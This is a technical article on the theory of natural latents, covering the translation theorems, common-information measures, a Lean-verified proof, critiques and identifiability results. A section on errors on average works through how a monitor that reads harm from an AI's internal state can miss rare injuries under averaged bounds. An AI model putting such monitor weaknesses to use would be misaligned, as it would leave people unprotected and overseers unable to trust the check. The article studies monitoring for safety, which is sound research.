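Wentworth and Lorell also treat the bias itself as an approximate natural latent, for both coins and dice, but the approximation is rougher than the result for the median might suggest. However long the batches are, a second batch of flips shrinks the uncertainty about the bias by a factor of √2, which means it adds half a bit of information that the first batch lacks. The two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits, so the bias is a reasonable summary of what they have in common, but not a nearly exact one. A coarse question about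 the bias, such as whether the coin favours heads, translates much better than the bias itself.

A more precise summary can be worse. Suppose Alice used the total number of heads in both batches instead of the bias. Subtracting the first batch's count from that total gives the second batch's count. The batches, which are independent given the bias, would therefore be dependent given the total, with a mediation error of about 5 bits.

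The bound in Wentworth and Lorell's proof gets worse as the number of observables grows beyond two. They recommend grouping observables into large chunks, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observables of 500 rolls each.

### Two older measures of common information

Information theorists asked what two variables have in common long before anyone applied the question to AI. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner defined common information as the entropy of the largest variable that can be computed with certainty from either X1 or X2 alone. This is the largest exactly redundant latent. In 1975 Aaron Wyner defined it as the smallest amount of information about X1 and X2 that a variable must carry to make them independent, which corresponds to the smallest mediator. The mutual information always lies between the two:

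Gács–Körner ≤ I(X1; X2) ≤ Wyner.

An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

| Observables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A copy with 10 per cent noise | 0 | 0.53 bits | 0.87 bits |
| Two batches of 1,000 flips | 0 | about 3.9 bits | at most about 4.9 bits |

Gács–Körner common information is zero for both the noisy copy and the coin, because any noise that makes every combination possible destroys exact redundancy. Gács and Körner stressed that their measure is usually far below the mutual information. Exact natural latents are therefore rare, so a theorem that allowed no error would apply to almost nothing outside mathematics. Wentworth and Lorell's contribution is largely to combine the two conditions, allow errors in both, and connect them to translation between models.

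### Earlier theorems

Their framework replaced several earlier attempts, including Wentworth's telephone theorem. The theorem is about a long chain of variables, X0 → X1 → X2 → ..., in which each depends only on the one before, like a message passed along a line of people. The information that Xt carries about X0 can never increase along the chain, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough along, each link passes on almost all of the information that remains, and a summary of Xt that keeps everything relevant to X0 stops changing. The theorem holds only in the limit, and the summary depends on how one divides the world into links.

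Suppose that over a finite chain of T steps, one part of a system almost certainly stays the same while the rest gets thoroughly mixed up. Then the part that stays the same is approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last.

The resampling definition of redundant information removed the need for a chain. Wentworth argued informally that the information that survives resampling includes the summaries from the telephone theorem. Resampling one link can't destroy such a summary, because later links still carry it. A similar argument covers minimal latents, but neither is a full proof.

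Wentworth also generalised the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a result from the 1930s about independent samples. Under the original theorem, if a fixed number of summary statistics captures all the information in the data about a distribution's parameters, however large the sample, then the distribution belongs to the exponential family, which includes the bell curve and other convenient distributions. Wentworth's version lets each variable depend on a few others, but allows a small number of exceptions. Wentworth hoped to show that natural abstractions act as such summaries. The details that an abstraction leaves out would then follow a simple distribution, and abstractions would be much easier to compute. But the proof that abstractions act this way contained an error, and by 2023 Wentworth thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the claim itself was false.

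Natural latents appeared late that year. The first version of the theorem, in Wentworth and Lorell's original post, allowed for errors, unlike the telephone theorem. But it used a weaker form of redundancy, which led to a problem that took more than two years to resolve.

### Stochastic and deterministic latents

In the original definition, a latent Λ counts as redundant if neither observable adds much about it once the other is known:

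I(Λ; X1|X2) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X2|X1) ≤ ε.

The two observables must give the same information about Λ, but they don't have to determine its value. Wentworth and Lorell call a mediator with this property a stochastic natural latent. If each observable alone nearly determines Λ, so that H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) are both small, Λ is a deterministic natural latent. They introduced this stricter version in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), and the 2025 theorems use it.

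A stochastic latent can carry any amount of irrelevant noise. The original post gives the example of a latent that combines a coin's bias with the rainfall in Honolulu on a certain day in 2033. The rainfall has nothing to do with the coin, so including it breaks none of the conditions. But if Alice's latent is the bias plus the rainfall, and Bob's is the bias plus the roll of a die, neither determines the other. One can prove only that each contains the information the other has about the coin flips, which is much less useful to someone who wants a translator.

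The coin's bias contains some of this noise. Written to five decimal places, it would still have about 12 bits of uncertainty after 1,000 flips, because the flips settle only the first digit or two. Many realistic candidates for natural latents contain similar noise. Stochastic latents are also easier to find in a dataset, by searching for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell therefore conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of a similar size. If so, they could use the cleaner, deterministic definition without losing generality.

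In the exact case, it is easy to prove that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one, because the table of probabilities must split into blocks and the block label is deterministic. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave an approximate example, in which the temperature of a bathroom affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, you can tell from either one whether the bathroom is above or below that threshold, but not its exact temperature. The exact temperature is a stochastic latent, and "above or below the threshold" is its deterministic counterpart.

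The right simplification is harder to find when there is no clear threshold. Suppose each of 32 coins is labelled with five binary digits that give its chance of heads, from 0 for 00000 to 1 for 11111. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it in two batches of 200. The first digit is easy to estimate from either batch, but the last is mostly guesswork. Dropping the later digits makes the label easier to recover but leaves more of the similarity between the batches unexplained. A proof has to show that, for every pair of observables, some compromise keeps both the recovery error and the unexplained similarity small.

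### The withdrawn proof

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. They hoped for a deterministic latent with two or three times the error of the stochastic one, and wanted the bound to hold for both large and small errors. In August they announced their own proof and closed the bounty.

In their proof, they first redrew the latent using only one of the observables, so that one of the redundancy conditions held exactly. This step relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) that redrawing the latent increases the other redundancy error by at most a factor of nine. They then considered latents for which no error could be reduced without increasing another. They showed that some values of such a latent could be merged, without increasing any error, until the latent was a function of the observables.

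Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who were studying the proof, found a case that broke this limit. Gillen assumed it was a rounding error, as Wentworth and Lorell had when they saw similar cases, but high-precision arithmetic confirmed the counterexample. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood found a family of cases in which the error grows without limit. The lemma's proof had used an approximation that works only when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1. The proof scaled both probabilities down, which makes their difference tiny but leaves their ratio unchanged.

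Wentworth and Lorell initially thought it more than 80 per cent likely that this was a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory. The two translation theorems were never affected, since they assume the stricter redundancy condition, but the problem raised doubts about how many realistic cases they covered.

Lorell soon recovered part of the argument by measuring error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the rest of the theory uses. Both measure how much two probability distributions differ. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) proved that redrawing a latent leaves each error at most five times the sum of the original errors. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves like an ordinary distance, in that going from one distribution to another by way of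 a third is never shorter than going directly. The proof uses this property, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence lacks, to add up the errors from successive steps. The result didn't settle the original conjecture, and Lorell was unsure whether the new measure was the right one for latents.

Meanwhile, evidence for the conjecture was growing. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) searched numerically for the best stochastic and deterministic latents for many pairs of observables, then compared their total errors. With two values per observable, the deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic total. With three, the worst reliable ratio was about 1.79. The searches could easily get stuck on suboptimal latents, especially for larger systems, so they could not rule out a higher ratio.

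Harwood and Gillen also tried to prove the conjecture using the two fallbacks, a constant and a copy of one observable. The conjecture would follow if no stochastic latent could have much less error than the better fallback. This can't work in general, because in the shared-bit example the constant and the copy each have an error of 1 bit, while c has none.

### The 2026 proof

On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a complete proof, which language models had helped to produce over about a month. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. For any two observables with finitely many possible values, and any latent Λ, there is a function Γ of the observables such that

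H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) + I(X1; X2|Γ) ≤ C × [I(Λ; X1|X2) + I(Λ; X2|X1) + I(X1; X2|Λ)],

with C = 1,771. The constant is the same however many values the observables have. Another researcher, who had written out the conjecture in Lean independently, confirmed that the proof covers that version too. The post announcing the withdrawn proof now links to the new one, but the forum version of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper still describes the problem as open.

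Others have since reduced C to 96 and proved versions for more than two observables, with constants that depend on the number of observables. They have also found a case where the ratio is at least 1.948, so the best possible constant is between 1.948 and 96. Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5.

The theorem bounds the total error but not each error separately, and the noisy copy shows why a version that did both would fail. Suppose Λ reveals X1 one time in ten, at random, and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.48 bits and its redundancy error is 0.05. Any deterministic latent that explains the observables at least as well has redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.47 bits, about ten times as much. If Λ revealed X1 one time in a hundred, the factor would be about a hundred. The total error need not increase, because the constant latent, which is deterministic, has a total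 error of 0.53 bits, the same as Λ's.

The new theorem also covers the case where Alice's concept is only a stochastic natural latent. Γ is nearly redundant, and both Λ and M mediate, so the first translation theorem implies that Γ is approximately a function of each. A simplified version of the concept therefore carries over to the AI, such as "above or below the threshold" instead of the exact temperature. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find that version, and Lorell has said that a constructive proof would be very welcome.

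The theorem's practical usefulness depends heavily on the size of C. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits, a C of 1,771 allows a deterministic error of 1.8 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept. A C of 96 allows about 0.1 bits, and a C of 2 would allow 0.002. For the coin's bias, the stochastic errors add up to about 1 bit, and a constant latent already achieves a total of 3.9 bits, so the theorem improves on that only if C is below 3.9.

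## Why do the theorems not yet apply to a trained network?

The translation theorems apply to any system that meets their conditions, but nobody has shown that a trained network meets them. A network could also meet every condition and still give engineers nothing they could use.

Two critical reviews from 2023 raised many of the known problems. One is by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who also divided the hypothesis into the narrower claims about universality and redundancy. The other is by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Both came out before Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents, which answered some of the objections.

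### Minds that only nearly agree

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to every outcome of the observables, which real minds never do. Small errors in mediation and redundancy do little harm, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which a small disagreement about the observables does much more.

Suppose a message of 1 million bits, X1, goes into a cable, and X2 comes out. Alice is almost certain that the cable works, so that X2 is a copy of X1, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ (about one in a quadrillion) that it is broken and outputs random bits. Bob has these two probabilities reversed. Alice can use the message itself as a latent, and Bob can use an empty latent. Each latent is natural in its owner's model to within about a billionth of a bit. But Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none,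 so no translation between them is possible.

The two models are only 50 bits apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the theory's usual measure, because 50 bits of evidence would turn either into the other. With longer messages and smaller probabilities, the difference between the latents grows exponentially with the distance between the models, while both latents become more exact.

Several readers replied that this is how concepts ought to behave. Alice and Bob expect opposite things from almost every message, so they hardly count as agreeing. A short scientific paper can also give its readers good reason to change how they divide up a subject. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* adds that two minds could in principle settle such differences by experiment. One message would be enough here, since a million matching bits would convince Bob that the cable works. But people can't settle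 every disagreement with an AI by experiment, especially disagreements about accidents they are trying to prevent.

The counterexample's own page suggests three repairs:

- Measure the distance between the models differently.
- Assume that both minds look for latents in a single true distribution of the environment.
- Allow only latents that survive updates.

For the last of these, one can build a latent by redrawing each observable at random given the others. In the cable example, the two redrawn latents still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the messages. A later addition proves a general bound for latents of this type, but the bound is weak and gets worse as the number of observables grows.

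For a yes-or-no concept, the main theorem already suggests a weaker requirement than full agreement. Suppose people read harm from the footage with one rule and from the sound with another, and let q be the probability, in Bob's model, that the two readings differ. If R is the reading from the footage and q is at most one half, then

H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + h(q), where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

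This follows from applying the theorem to Bob's model alone. If Bob expects the readings to differ 1 per cent of the time, and M mediates exactly, the error is at most 0.08 bits. Bob can still disagree with us about much else, including how often harm occurs.

An AI that predicts better than we do could still break this weaker condition. One reader hoped that if a superintelligence predicted some part of the world only slightly better than people do, its concepts there would have to map onto ours. Wentworth agreed that this would follow if the theorems tolerated approximate agreement, but said they don't always. Suppose the AI learned that microphones miss many injuries. It would no longer expect the two readings to match, and the guarantee about "harm" would weaken where the AI knew more than we did.

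### The Solomonoff version

According to the discussion under *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell's best way around the problem is to assume that both minds start from a universal prior. This kind of prior, devised by Ray Solomonoff, favours hypotheses that short computer programs can express, halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program.

The theorem then concerns the lengths of programs instead of probabilities. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Mediation becomes the condition that the shortest description of all the data splits, with little waste, into one shared part M and a separate part for each observation. Redundancy becomes the condition that R can serve as the first part of a nearly shortest description of any single observation. If both hold, a short program computes R from M:

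K(R|M) ≤ O(ε_med + ε_red + log K(X)).

The O means "up to a constant factor". Two minds with different universal priors are like two programmers who use different languages. A program that translates one language into the other has a fixed length, which is added to the error, so the cable problem disappears.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the result with a customer who walks into a bar in a foreign country, points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. If the customer and the bartender both compress what they have seen nearly as well as possible, and the drinks fall into independent groups that each have a natural latent, the two will sort the drinks the same way, so the customer will get the expected drink.

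This result only partly solves the problem. Both minds must still observe the same data, as one commenter objected, whereas a person and a network learn from very different experiences. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and neither people nor networks approach the shortest description of what they see. The program that translates between a brain's "language" and a network's could also be enormous. Even a short program can take longer than the age of the universe to run, so the result does not help an engineer who needs an answer before a machine moves.

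### Raw copies

An AI that just stores its footage satisfies the mediation condition, even though no single bit of that footage represents harm. The theorem can therefore hold for an AI that has no separate concept of harm.

Trained networks can easily satisfy the mediation condition. Suppose a network receives footage and predicts the sound, one layer at a time, with no connections that skip a layer. The footage can affect the prediction only through the activity of each layer, so according to the network's predictions, every layer mediates between footage and sound. The theorem therefore applies equally to the first layer, which may hold little more than pixels, and to the last, so it can't show where in the network the concept forms or whether it forms at all.

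To rule out raw copies, researchers would also have to find activity that can be worked out from either observable alone. Raw footage fails this condition because nobody can reconstruct every pixel from the sound. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* proposes looking for directions in a network's activity that meet both conditions, but the theorem doesn't imply that a network will contain any such activity. The network may spread the concept over many parts that all have other functions too, as in the shared-bit example, where neither of Bob's bits reveals c but the pair does.

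### Information that nobody can get at

Chan, Lang and Jenner object that entropy is the wrong measure of how easily a concept translates, because a one-way function can make data impractical to recover without losing information. If Bob's latent is a copy of the footage scrambled this way, the conditional entropy H(R|M) is still zero, but no engineer could build the translator.

The reviewers concluded that a complete theory must cover how minds represent abstractions, as well as what information the abstractions contain. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, already addresses representation to some extent in his version of the universality claim, which is that different networks form similar circuits. One form of information theory counts only the information that a reader with limited computing power could extract, though rebuilding the theorems on it might take substantial work.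 Wentworth fully agreed with the criticism and said in 2023 that representation had become the main focus of the work.

This problem has a partial solution, because a network must be able to unscramble any information it uses. For example, M might hold the footage in scrambled form, while the network's later layers can still generate the sound the network predicts. Engineers can run those layers and apply the human rule for hearing harm to the result. If harm is redundant and the network predicts well, the answer will usually be right, and the translator will take little more time to run than the network.

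This translator is useful when the AI can predict what the sensors will record. One commenter imagined sending an AI to gather evidence about future observations, then reading the concept from its internal state without waiting for the observations. But the translator can reveal only what the sensors would eventually show, and the same commenter noted that people often care about things they can't determine from ordinary sensors.

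### Which variables?

The theorems take as given a division of the world into X1 and X2, and whether a natural latent exists can depend on which division is chosen. Chan, Lang and Jenner show this with two particles on a line that are always on the same side of a central point. Either particle's position reveals which side both are on, so the two positions share redundant information. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles, which may share no information.

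For example, suppose the centre of mass is between 1 and 2 metres from the central point, on either side with equal probability, and the separation is an independent random number between −1 and 1 metre. Each particle is at most half a metre from the centre of mass, so both are always on the same side of the central point as the centre of mass, which makes "left or right" fully redundant between the two positions. The centre of mass and the separation contain the same facts as the two positions, but the separation gives no information about the side, so the only redundant latent in that description is a constant.

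Wentworth replied that the universe has a strongly preferred division, because physical influence is local. Variables that blend the states of several distant patches of space make little sense, and an agent's senses won't normally deliver them either. People can still describe each patch however they like, for instance in different units or coordinates, but this is harmless because any reversible change to X1 alone, or to X2 alone, leaves every entropy in the theorems unchanged.

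Jenner was tentatively sceptical that reasonable descriptions can always be split into local ones. For example, a centre of mass plus distances from it is a sensible way to describe many particles. Many small local changes can also add up to a global one if the patches overlap. Physicists trying to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction face a similar choice of variables, and one of them told the reviewers that several researchers in the field also rely on locality. That makes Wentworth's answer more credible for physical objects, but it doesn't provide the rule Jenner found missing for dividing up a system.

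Locality helps less with abstract concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a redundant latent is the colour of a bicycle, which any small patch of the bicycle in a photograph reveals. But as one reader pointed out, if a rug, a sweater and a bottle are lying on a floor, no single object reveals that there are three. One could instead treat whole groups of three as the observables, but someone has to choose the groups, and a mind without the concept of three might never choose them.

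When the data come from a camera and a microphone, engineers can make the division themselves. A safety argument could reasonably use that division if it was fixed before anyone looked for a latent. Otherwise, people could keep trying new divisions until one produced the concept they wanted.

### Infinite limits and finite scales

The early theorems describe what information survives over unlimited distances, where even a gear's speed is lost, but everyday concepts matter over short distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore wanted to know whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate at finite scales or change gradually from one to the next, which the telephone theorem can't settle. The theorem also doesn't show that the surviving summary is small, since it holds even for a chain that passes everything on unchanged. Wentworth conceded that his claim about this was too strong.

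Soares pressed the same point in long conversations with Wentworth. Soares shared the programme's hope that concepts such as "window" resemble energy in a gas. Anyone who can't track every particle has to use energy to predict the gas, and a more intelligent observer would find no better summary. But one of Wentworth's central results turned out to need infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows. Soares also found a case in which the infinite result was not the limit of the finite ones, so it could not serve as an approximation for a very large number of windows.

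A second criticism concerned Wentworth's generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. The theorem assumes that a small set of statistics summarises the data. Soares argued that this assumes most of what needed explaining, which was why such summaries are possible at all. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. Overall, Soares thought Wentworth had good intuitions and a worthwhile goal but had oversold the mathematics. Another researcher, who had asked Wentworth about the work every month or two, didn't feel misled, because Wentworth had always described it as an early search for the right definitions.

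Natural latents largely answer the objection about infinity. When Wentworth and Lorell introduced them in late 2023, they wrote that the new framework handled approximation well, which earlier versions had not. The main theorem needs only two observables and gives an error in bits. But exact natural latents are so rare that *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calls them "measure-zero objects". What the theorem guarantees for a real camera and microphone therefore depends on how large the errors are, which only measurement can show. The theorem also doesn't select a scale. It applies to two patches of a gear as readily as to two galaxies, so someone still has to decide which pair matters.

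### What training finds

Soares expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other abstractions, and that which ones a mind paid attention to would depend heavily on its architecture, training and goals. The newer theorems don't address this objection, which matters more for safety than the one about infinity.

In an online comment, Adragna illustrates the problem with a collection of dogs. All of them share whatever makes something a dog, but the grey three-legged ones share something more, and so might any other subset. A set of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets. If many of those subsets have natural latents of their own, the conditions don't determine which of these latents an AI will learn.

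In the discussion under *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, Wentworth answered a commenter's similar question by saying that latents spread over more of space and time are more likely to be useful. What cats have in common is relevant wherever there are cats, while one cat's genome is relevant only near that cat. An agent that meets the same cat every day also has reason to learn about that cat in particular. The commenter was not convinced, because what cats share may not be what matters most about them. A mouse needs to know how to avoid being eaten, and someone managing an island's wildlife might care only about the cats' total effect on birds.

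The answer gives a plausible rule of thumb, but a theorem about training would have to establish much more. The translation theorems do not include a learner. One later reviewer argued that the programme needs to engage with learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data and computation a learner needs to acquire a given pattern.

Some exact natural latents are very hard for neural networks to learn. Suppose X1 and X2 are long strings of random bits, except that a certain 50 bits of X1 contain an odd number of ones exactly when a certain 50 bits of X2 do. Whether that number is odd or even is then an exact natural latent. An algorithm from linear algebra could find this pattern quickly from enough examples. Neural networks learn by gradual adjustment, which usually fails on patterns like this because a network that uses only 49 of the 50 bits does no better than guessing. People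 wouldn't notice the pattern either, so the example isn't evidence against shared human concepts.

Wentworth is also looking for "selection theorems", which would show that systems under a given pressure, such as evolution or training, develop a given property. A selection theorem for natural latents would fill this gap. So far there are only informal arguments, for example that a network with a narrow channel should tend to use the smallest mediator.

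### Errors on average

The theorems bound the average uncertainty about a concept, but a safety case has to cover the worst situations. Suppose the bound for "a person is being harmed" is 0.12 bits, as for Carol's coin. A best guess that is wrong with probability p leaves at least 2p bits of uncertainty, so the best guess here is wrong at most 6 per cent of the time, averaged over all situations.

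All of those errors could be failures to detect harm. For example, in 8,800 of 10,000 recordings, M might show for certain that nobody is being harmed. In the other 1,200, M leaves a 50 per cent chance of harm, and harm occurs in 600. The average uncertainty about harm is then 0.12 bits. A translator that answers "no harm" when the chance is 50 per cent is right 94 per cent of the time but misses all 600 cases of harm.

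A monitor could easily remedy this case by stopping the machine whenever the chance of harm exceeded, say, 10 per cent. It would catch all 600 injuries but also make 600 needless stops. This works only if M carries some warning of harm, and a bound of 0.12 bits doesn't guarantee any if harm occurs in fewer than about 1.6 per cent of recordings. Without any warning, the monitor would have to stop the machine either always or never.

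We can work out how small the error must be to protect people from a rare harm. If harm occurs with probability p and the error is at most ε, then among the harmful cases alone,

average of −log₂ P(harm|M) ≤ ε/p.

If harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 recordings, an error of 0.0001 bits would mean that the probability M gives to harm when it occurs has a geometric mean of at least 93 per cent. That error is 1,200 times smaller than 0.12 bits. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over the situations that the two minds expect. A few injuries of an unusual type could still go unnoticed, and the guarantee would no longer hold if the warehouse changed.

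### Direct tests

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought it worrying that no major experiment had appeared by 2023, since Wentworth had begun the theoretical work partly to make experiments possible. Wentworth had done some small ones, including simple checks in 2022 on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. These checks tested the older idea of information that survives at a distance, not mediation or redundancy. An attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid whose cells live or die according to their neighbours, mostly failed, but a related calculation on an image-generating network worked quite well. Wentworth hadn't written up either of the last two experiments by the time of the review.

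Wentworth argued in defence that the theory's unresolved details also make it hard to know whether an experiment is measuring the right thing. The aim was to learn quickly rather than to persuade outsiders. This is a reasonable way to begin a research programme, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence to assess.

The reviewers proposed two experiments on MNIST. In the first, researchers would train a network to find the summary of each image that contains the least information while still making the image's 784 pixels independent of each other once the summary is known. If the theory is right, the summary should contain roughly the digit and the style of handwriting. In the second, they would repeatedly redraw each pixel at random, given all the others. The digit and its style should remain while the accidental details disappear. As a check, researchers could repeat the first experiment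 with only one digit, such as sixes, and see whether the summary keeps only the style. The reviewers warned that the calculations might be intractable, that the trained model might match the real images poorly, and that people might be unable to interpret even a good summary.

Machine-learning researchers have tested related methods on pairs of artificial images. They control which factors the two images share, such as shape or colour, so they can check whether a network separates the shared factors from the rest. But the researchers train the network to make this separation, so the tests don't show whether an ordinary network forms natural latents without such training.

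Nobody seems to have published a test of both conditions on a large network trained for ordinary purposes, even in 2025 or 2026. When a reader asked how to find natural latents in Llama, Meta's family of language models, Wentworth replied that researchers would typically find a candidate signal by whatever method worked, then check whether it was natural. Wentworth called it a big open question whether those checks would mostly be statistical tests on sampled data or an analysis of how the network works.

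A proper test would start with two observables and a concept that people can label reliably. Researchers would then estimate four quantities, where A is the activity they suspect encodes the concept.

| Quantity | How to estimate it | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| H(R\|X1) and H(R\|X2) | Train a classifier to recover the human label from one observable | Tends to be too high, which is safe |
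| I(X1; X2\|M) | See how much better one can predict X2 from M and X1 together than from M alone | Can be too low, which is unsafe |
| H(R\|M) | Train a classifier to recover the label from the network's activity | Tends to be too high, which is safe |
| H(A\|X1) and H(A\|X2) | Train a model to predict A from one observable | Tends to be too high, which is safe |

The mediation error is the hardest to bound. A classifier's success proves that the information is there, but when researchers find no remaining dependence between footage and sound, their predictor may be too weak to detect it. A layer that mediates by construction avoids this problem, but only within the network's own predictions, which may be wrong about the world.

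Researchers would also have to decide how finely to measure A. The last few digits of an activity value may be noise that can't be predicted from either observable, so an unrounded signal could fail the redundancy test even if its first digit matched the human concept perfectly. High mutual information between the observables would not be enough either, because there may be no single variable that carries it, as *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out. Useful controls would include an untrained network and the raw footage, which always passes the mediation test.

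If researchers use a classifier to show that H(R|M) is small, that classifier is already a translator, so they don't need a theorem for that concept. The theorem would be more useful for concepts that people can't label in advance. Before relying on it there, researchers would want to check that its bound holds for many labelled concepts in many networks and is low enough to be informative.

AI systems now prove conjectures that had been open for decades, and language models helped Lorell settle the conjecture about stochastic latents in about a month. The main obstacle is now probably finding a theorem worth proving whose premises a real network meets, rather than finding the proof, though this is an inference. Such a theorem would have to include the network's size, training data and measured prediction error, and bound both the translator's running time and the number of injuries it could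 miss.

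## Do other theories of representation offer a better guarantee?

The theory of natural latents is one of several attempts to prove that systems learning from the same data end up with the same concepts. Identifiability theory can guarantee a simpler translator, but so far mainly between two networks of the same type. A newer theory called condensation handles many overlapping concepts at once, but requires the AI to meet stricter conditions. Research on learning dynamics includes the training process, which the translation theorems leave out, but its exact results cover only very simple networks. None of these theories yet guarantees that a trained network shares a particular human concept.

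### When data determine a model

A statistical model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters could produce a given distribution of data. If p_θ is the distribution that parameters θ produce, then

p_θ′ = p_θ implies θ′ = θ.

Neural networks almost never meet this definition. As Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not what the network computes. This ambiguity is harmless, so researchers ask the weaker question of how much the parameters or representations can vary while the distribution stays the same.

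Without further restrictions, latent-variable models can fit the same data with latents that differ too much to guarantee a match with human concepts. Suppose a program generates pictures of a box on a warehouse floor from two latents, the box's east–west and north–south positions, which follow independent bell curves of equal width. A second program uses the box's positions along the two diagonals instead. Because the joint distribution of the positions is the same in every direction, the diagonal positions are also independent, and both programs can produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. A third program could rotate each ring of points around the centre by a different angle, which turns straight lines into spirals, and still produce the same pictures with the same probabilities.

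If a model samples latents z and produces the picture d(z), a second model could use r(z) as its latents, where r is any invertible function, and undo r before producing the picture. Both models produce the same pictures, so more pictures won't help to choose between them. According to *Indeterminacy and Strong Identifiability in Generative Models* (2022), most modern generative models have ambiguities that even infinite data can't resolve.

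Researchers can restore uniqueness with an auxiliary variable, meaning extra information about where each data point came from. Suppose we know whether each picture comes from the day or night shift. By day both compass positions have a variance of 1, but at night the east–west variance rises to 4. The compass positions are independent on both shifts. The diagonal positions are independent by day but have a covariance of magnitude 1.5 at night, so requiring independence on both shifts rules them out.

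Interventions can also distinguish compass coordinates from diagonal ones, because pushing the box due east changes one compass coordinate but both diagonal ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that proofs based on interventions typically need data from several interventions on the latents. Such data is easy to collect for a box, but nobody should intervene on whether a person is being harmed. For concepts that are linear functions of a model's latents, *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024) requires only data conditioned on the concept, such as recordings in which harm is known to have occurred.

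One can also restrict the model class. For example, a triangular model lets the first output depend only on the first latent, the second output only on the first two latents, and so on. This can make the answer unique without making it correct, because the world may not follow the restriction.

These results would be more useful for safety if they also covered new situations. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, study how variation across observed attributes determines a model's latents, and how those latents determine what to expect for unobserved attributes. But the assumptions behind most of these theorems concern the process that generated the data, so we can't confirm them by inspecting a trained network.

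### Networks that make the same predictions

Roeder and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing two networks with each other instead of with the world. Their theorem covers many networks that choose from a list of outputs, including image classifiers and the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Such a network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), which is its last internal representation. Each possible output y also has a list of M numbers, g(y). The network's probability for y is

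p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. The denominator cancels when we compare two outputs, a and b:

log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

The log odds of a against b are therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in f(x). If we take M pairs of outputs whose weights are linearly independent, their log odds determine f(x) through a linear map. A second network that makes the same predictions has the same log odds, which determine its representation f′(x) in the same way. So there is an invertible matrix A such that, for every input,

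f′(x) = A f(x).

The theorem requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, varied enough to supply the independent weights. This is easy for GPT-2, whose vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) is far larger than M.

A matrix is a much better translator than entropy alone can guarantee, because it runs quickly and engineers can fit it from examples. If a weighted sum of one network's last-layer activity detects danger, the matrix gives the weights for an equivalent detector in the other network. This could help a company that replaces one model with another.

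The result is less helpful for comparing a network with a person, because nobody has shown that a brain belongs to this family of models. The last layer also contains only the same information as the network's output probabilities, so agreement there reveals little about the concepts used in earlier layers. Individual neurons need not match, since A can mix all M numbers together.

Other researchers have tried to extend the theorem in both directions. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) relates the learned representation to the latents that generated the data, assuming training reaches the best possible loss. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives an approximate result for any internal layer of a broad class of models, including those that predict the next token.

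### Networks that make nearly the same predictions

Real networks never make exactly the same predictions, and the theorem's conclusion can fail badly when their predictions are almost the same. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that it can fail in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* by building pairs of networks whose predictions become ever closer while their representations stay far apart.

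The construction is easiest to picture with two-dimensional representations. In the first network, the label vectors g(y) all have length ρ and point in different directions around a circle. Each image's representation lies closest to the direction of its correct label. The second network arranges the labels in a different order around the circle, and each image's representation moves with its label. With a suitable reordering, no linear map turns one set of representations into the other. But as ρ grows, both networks put nearly all their probability on each image's correct label, so their predictions converge.

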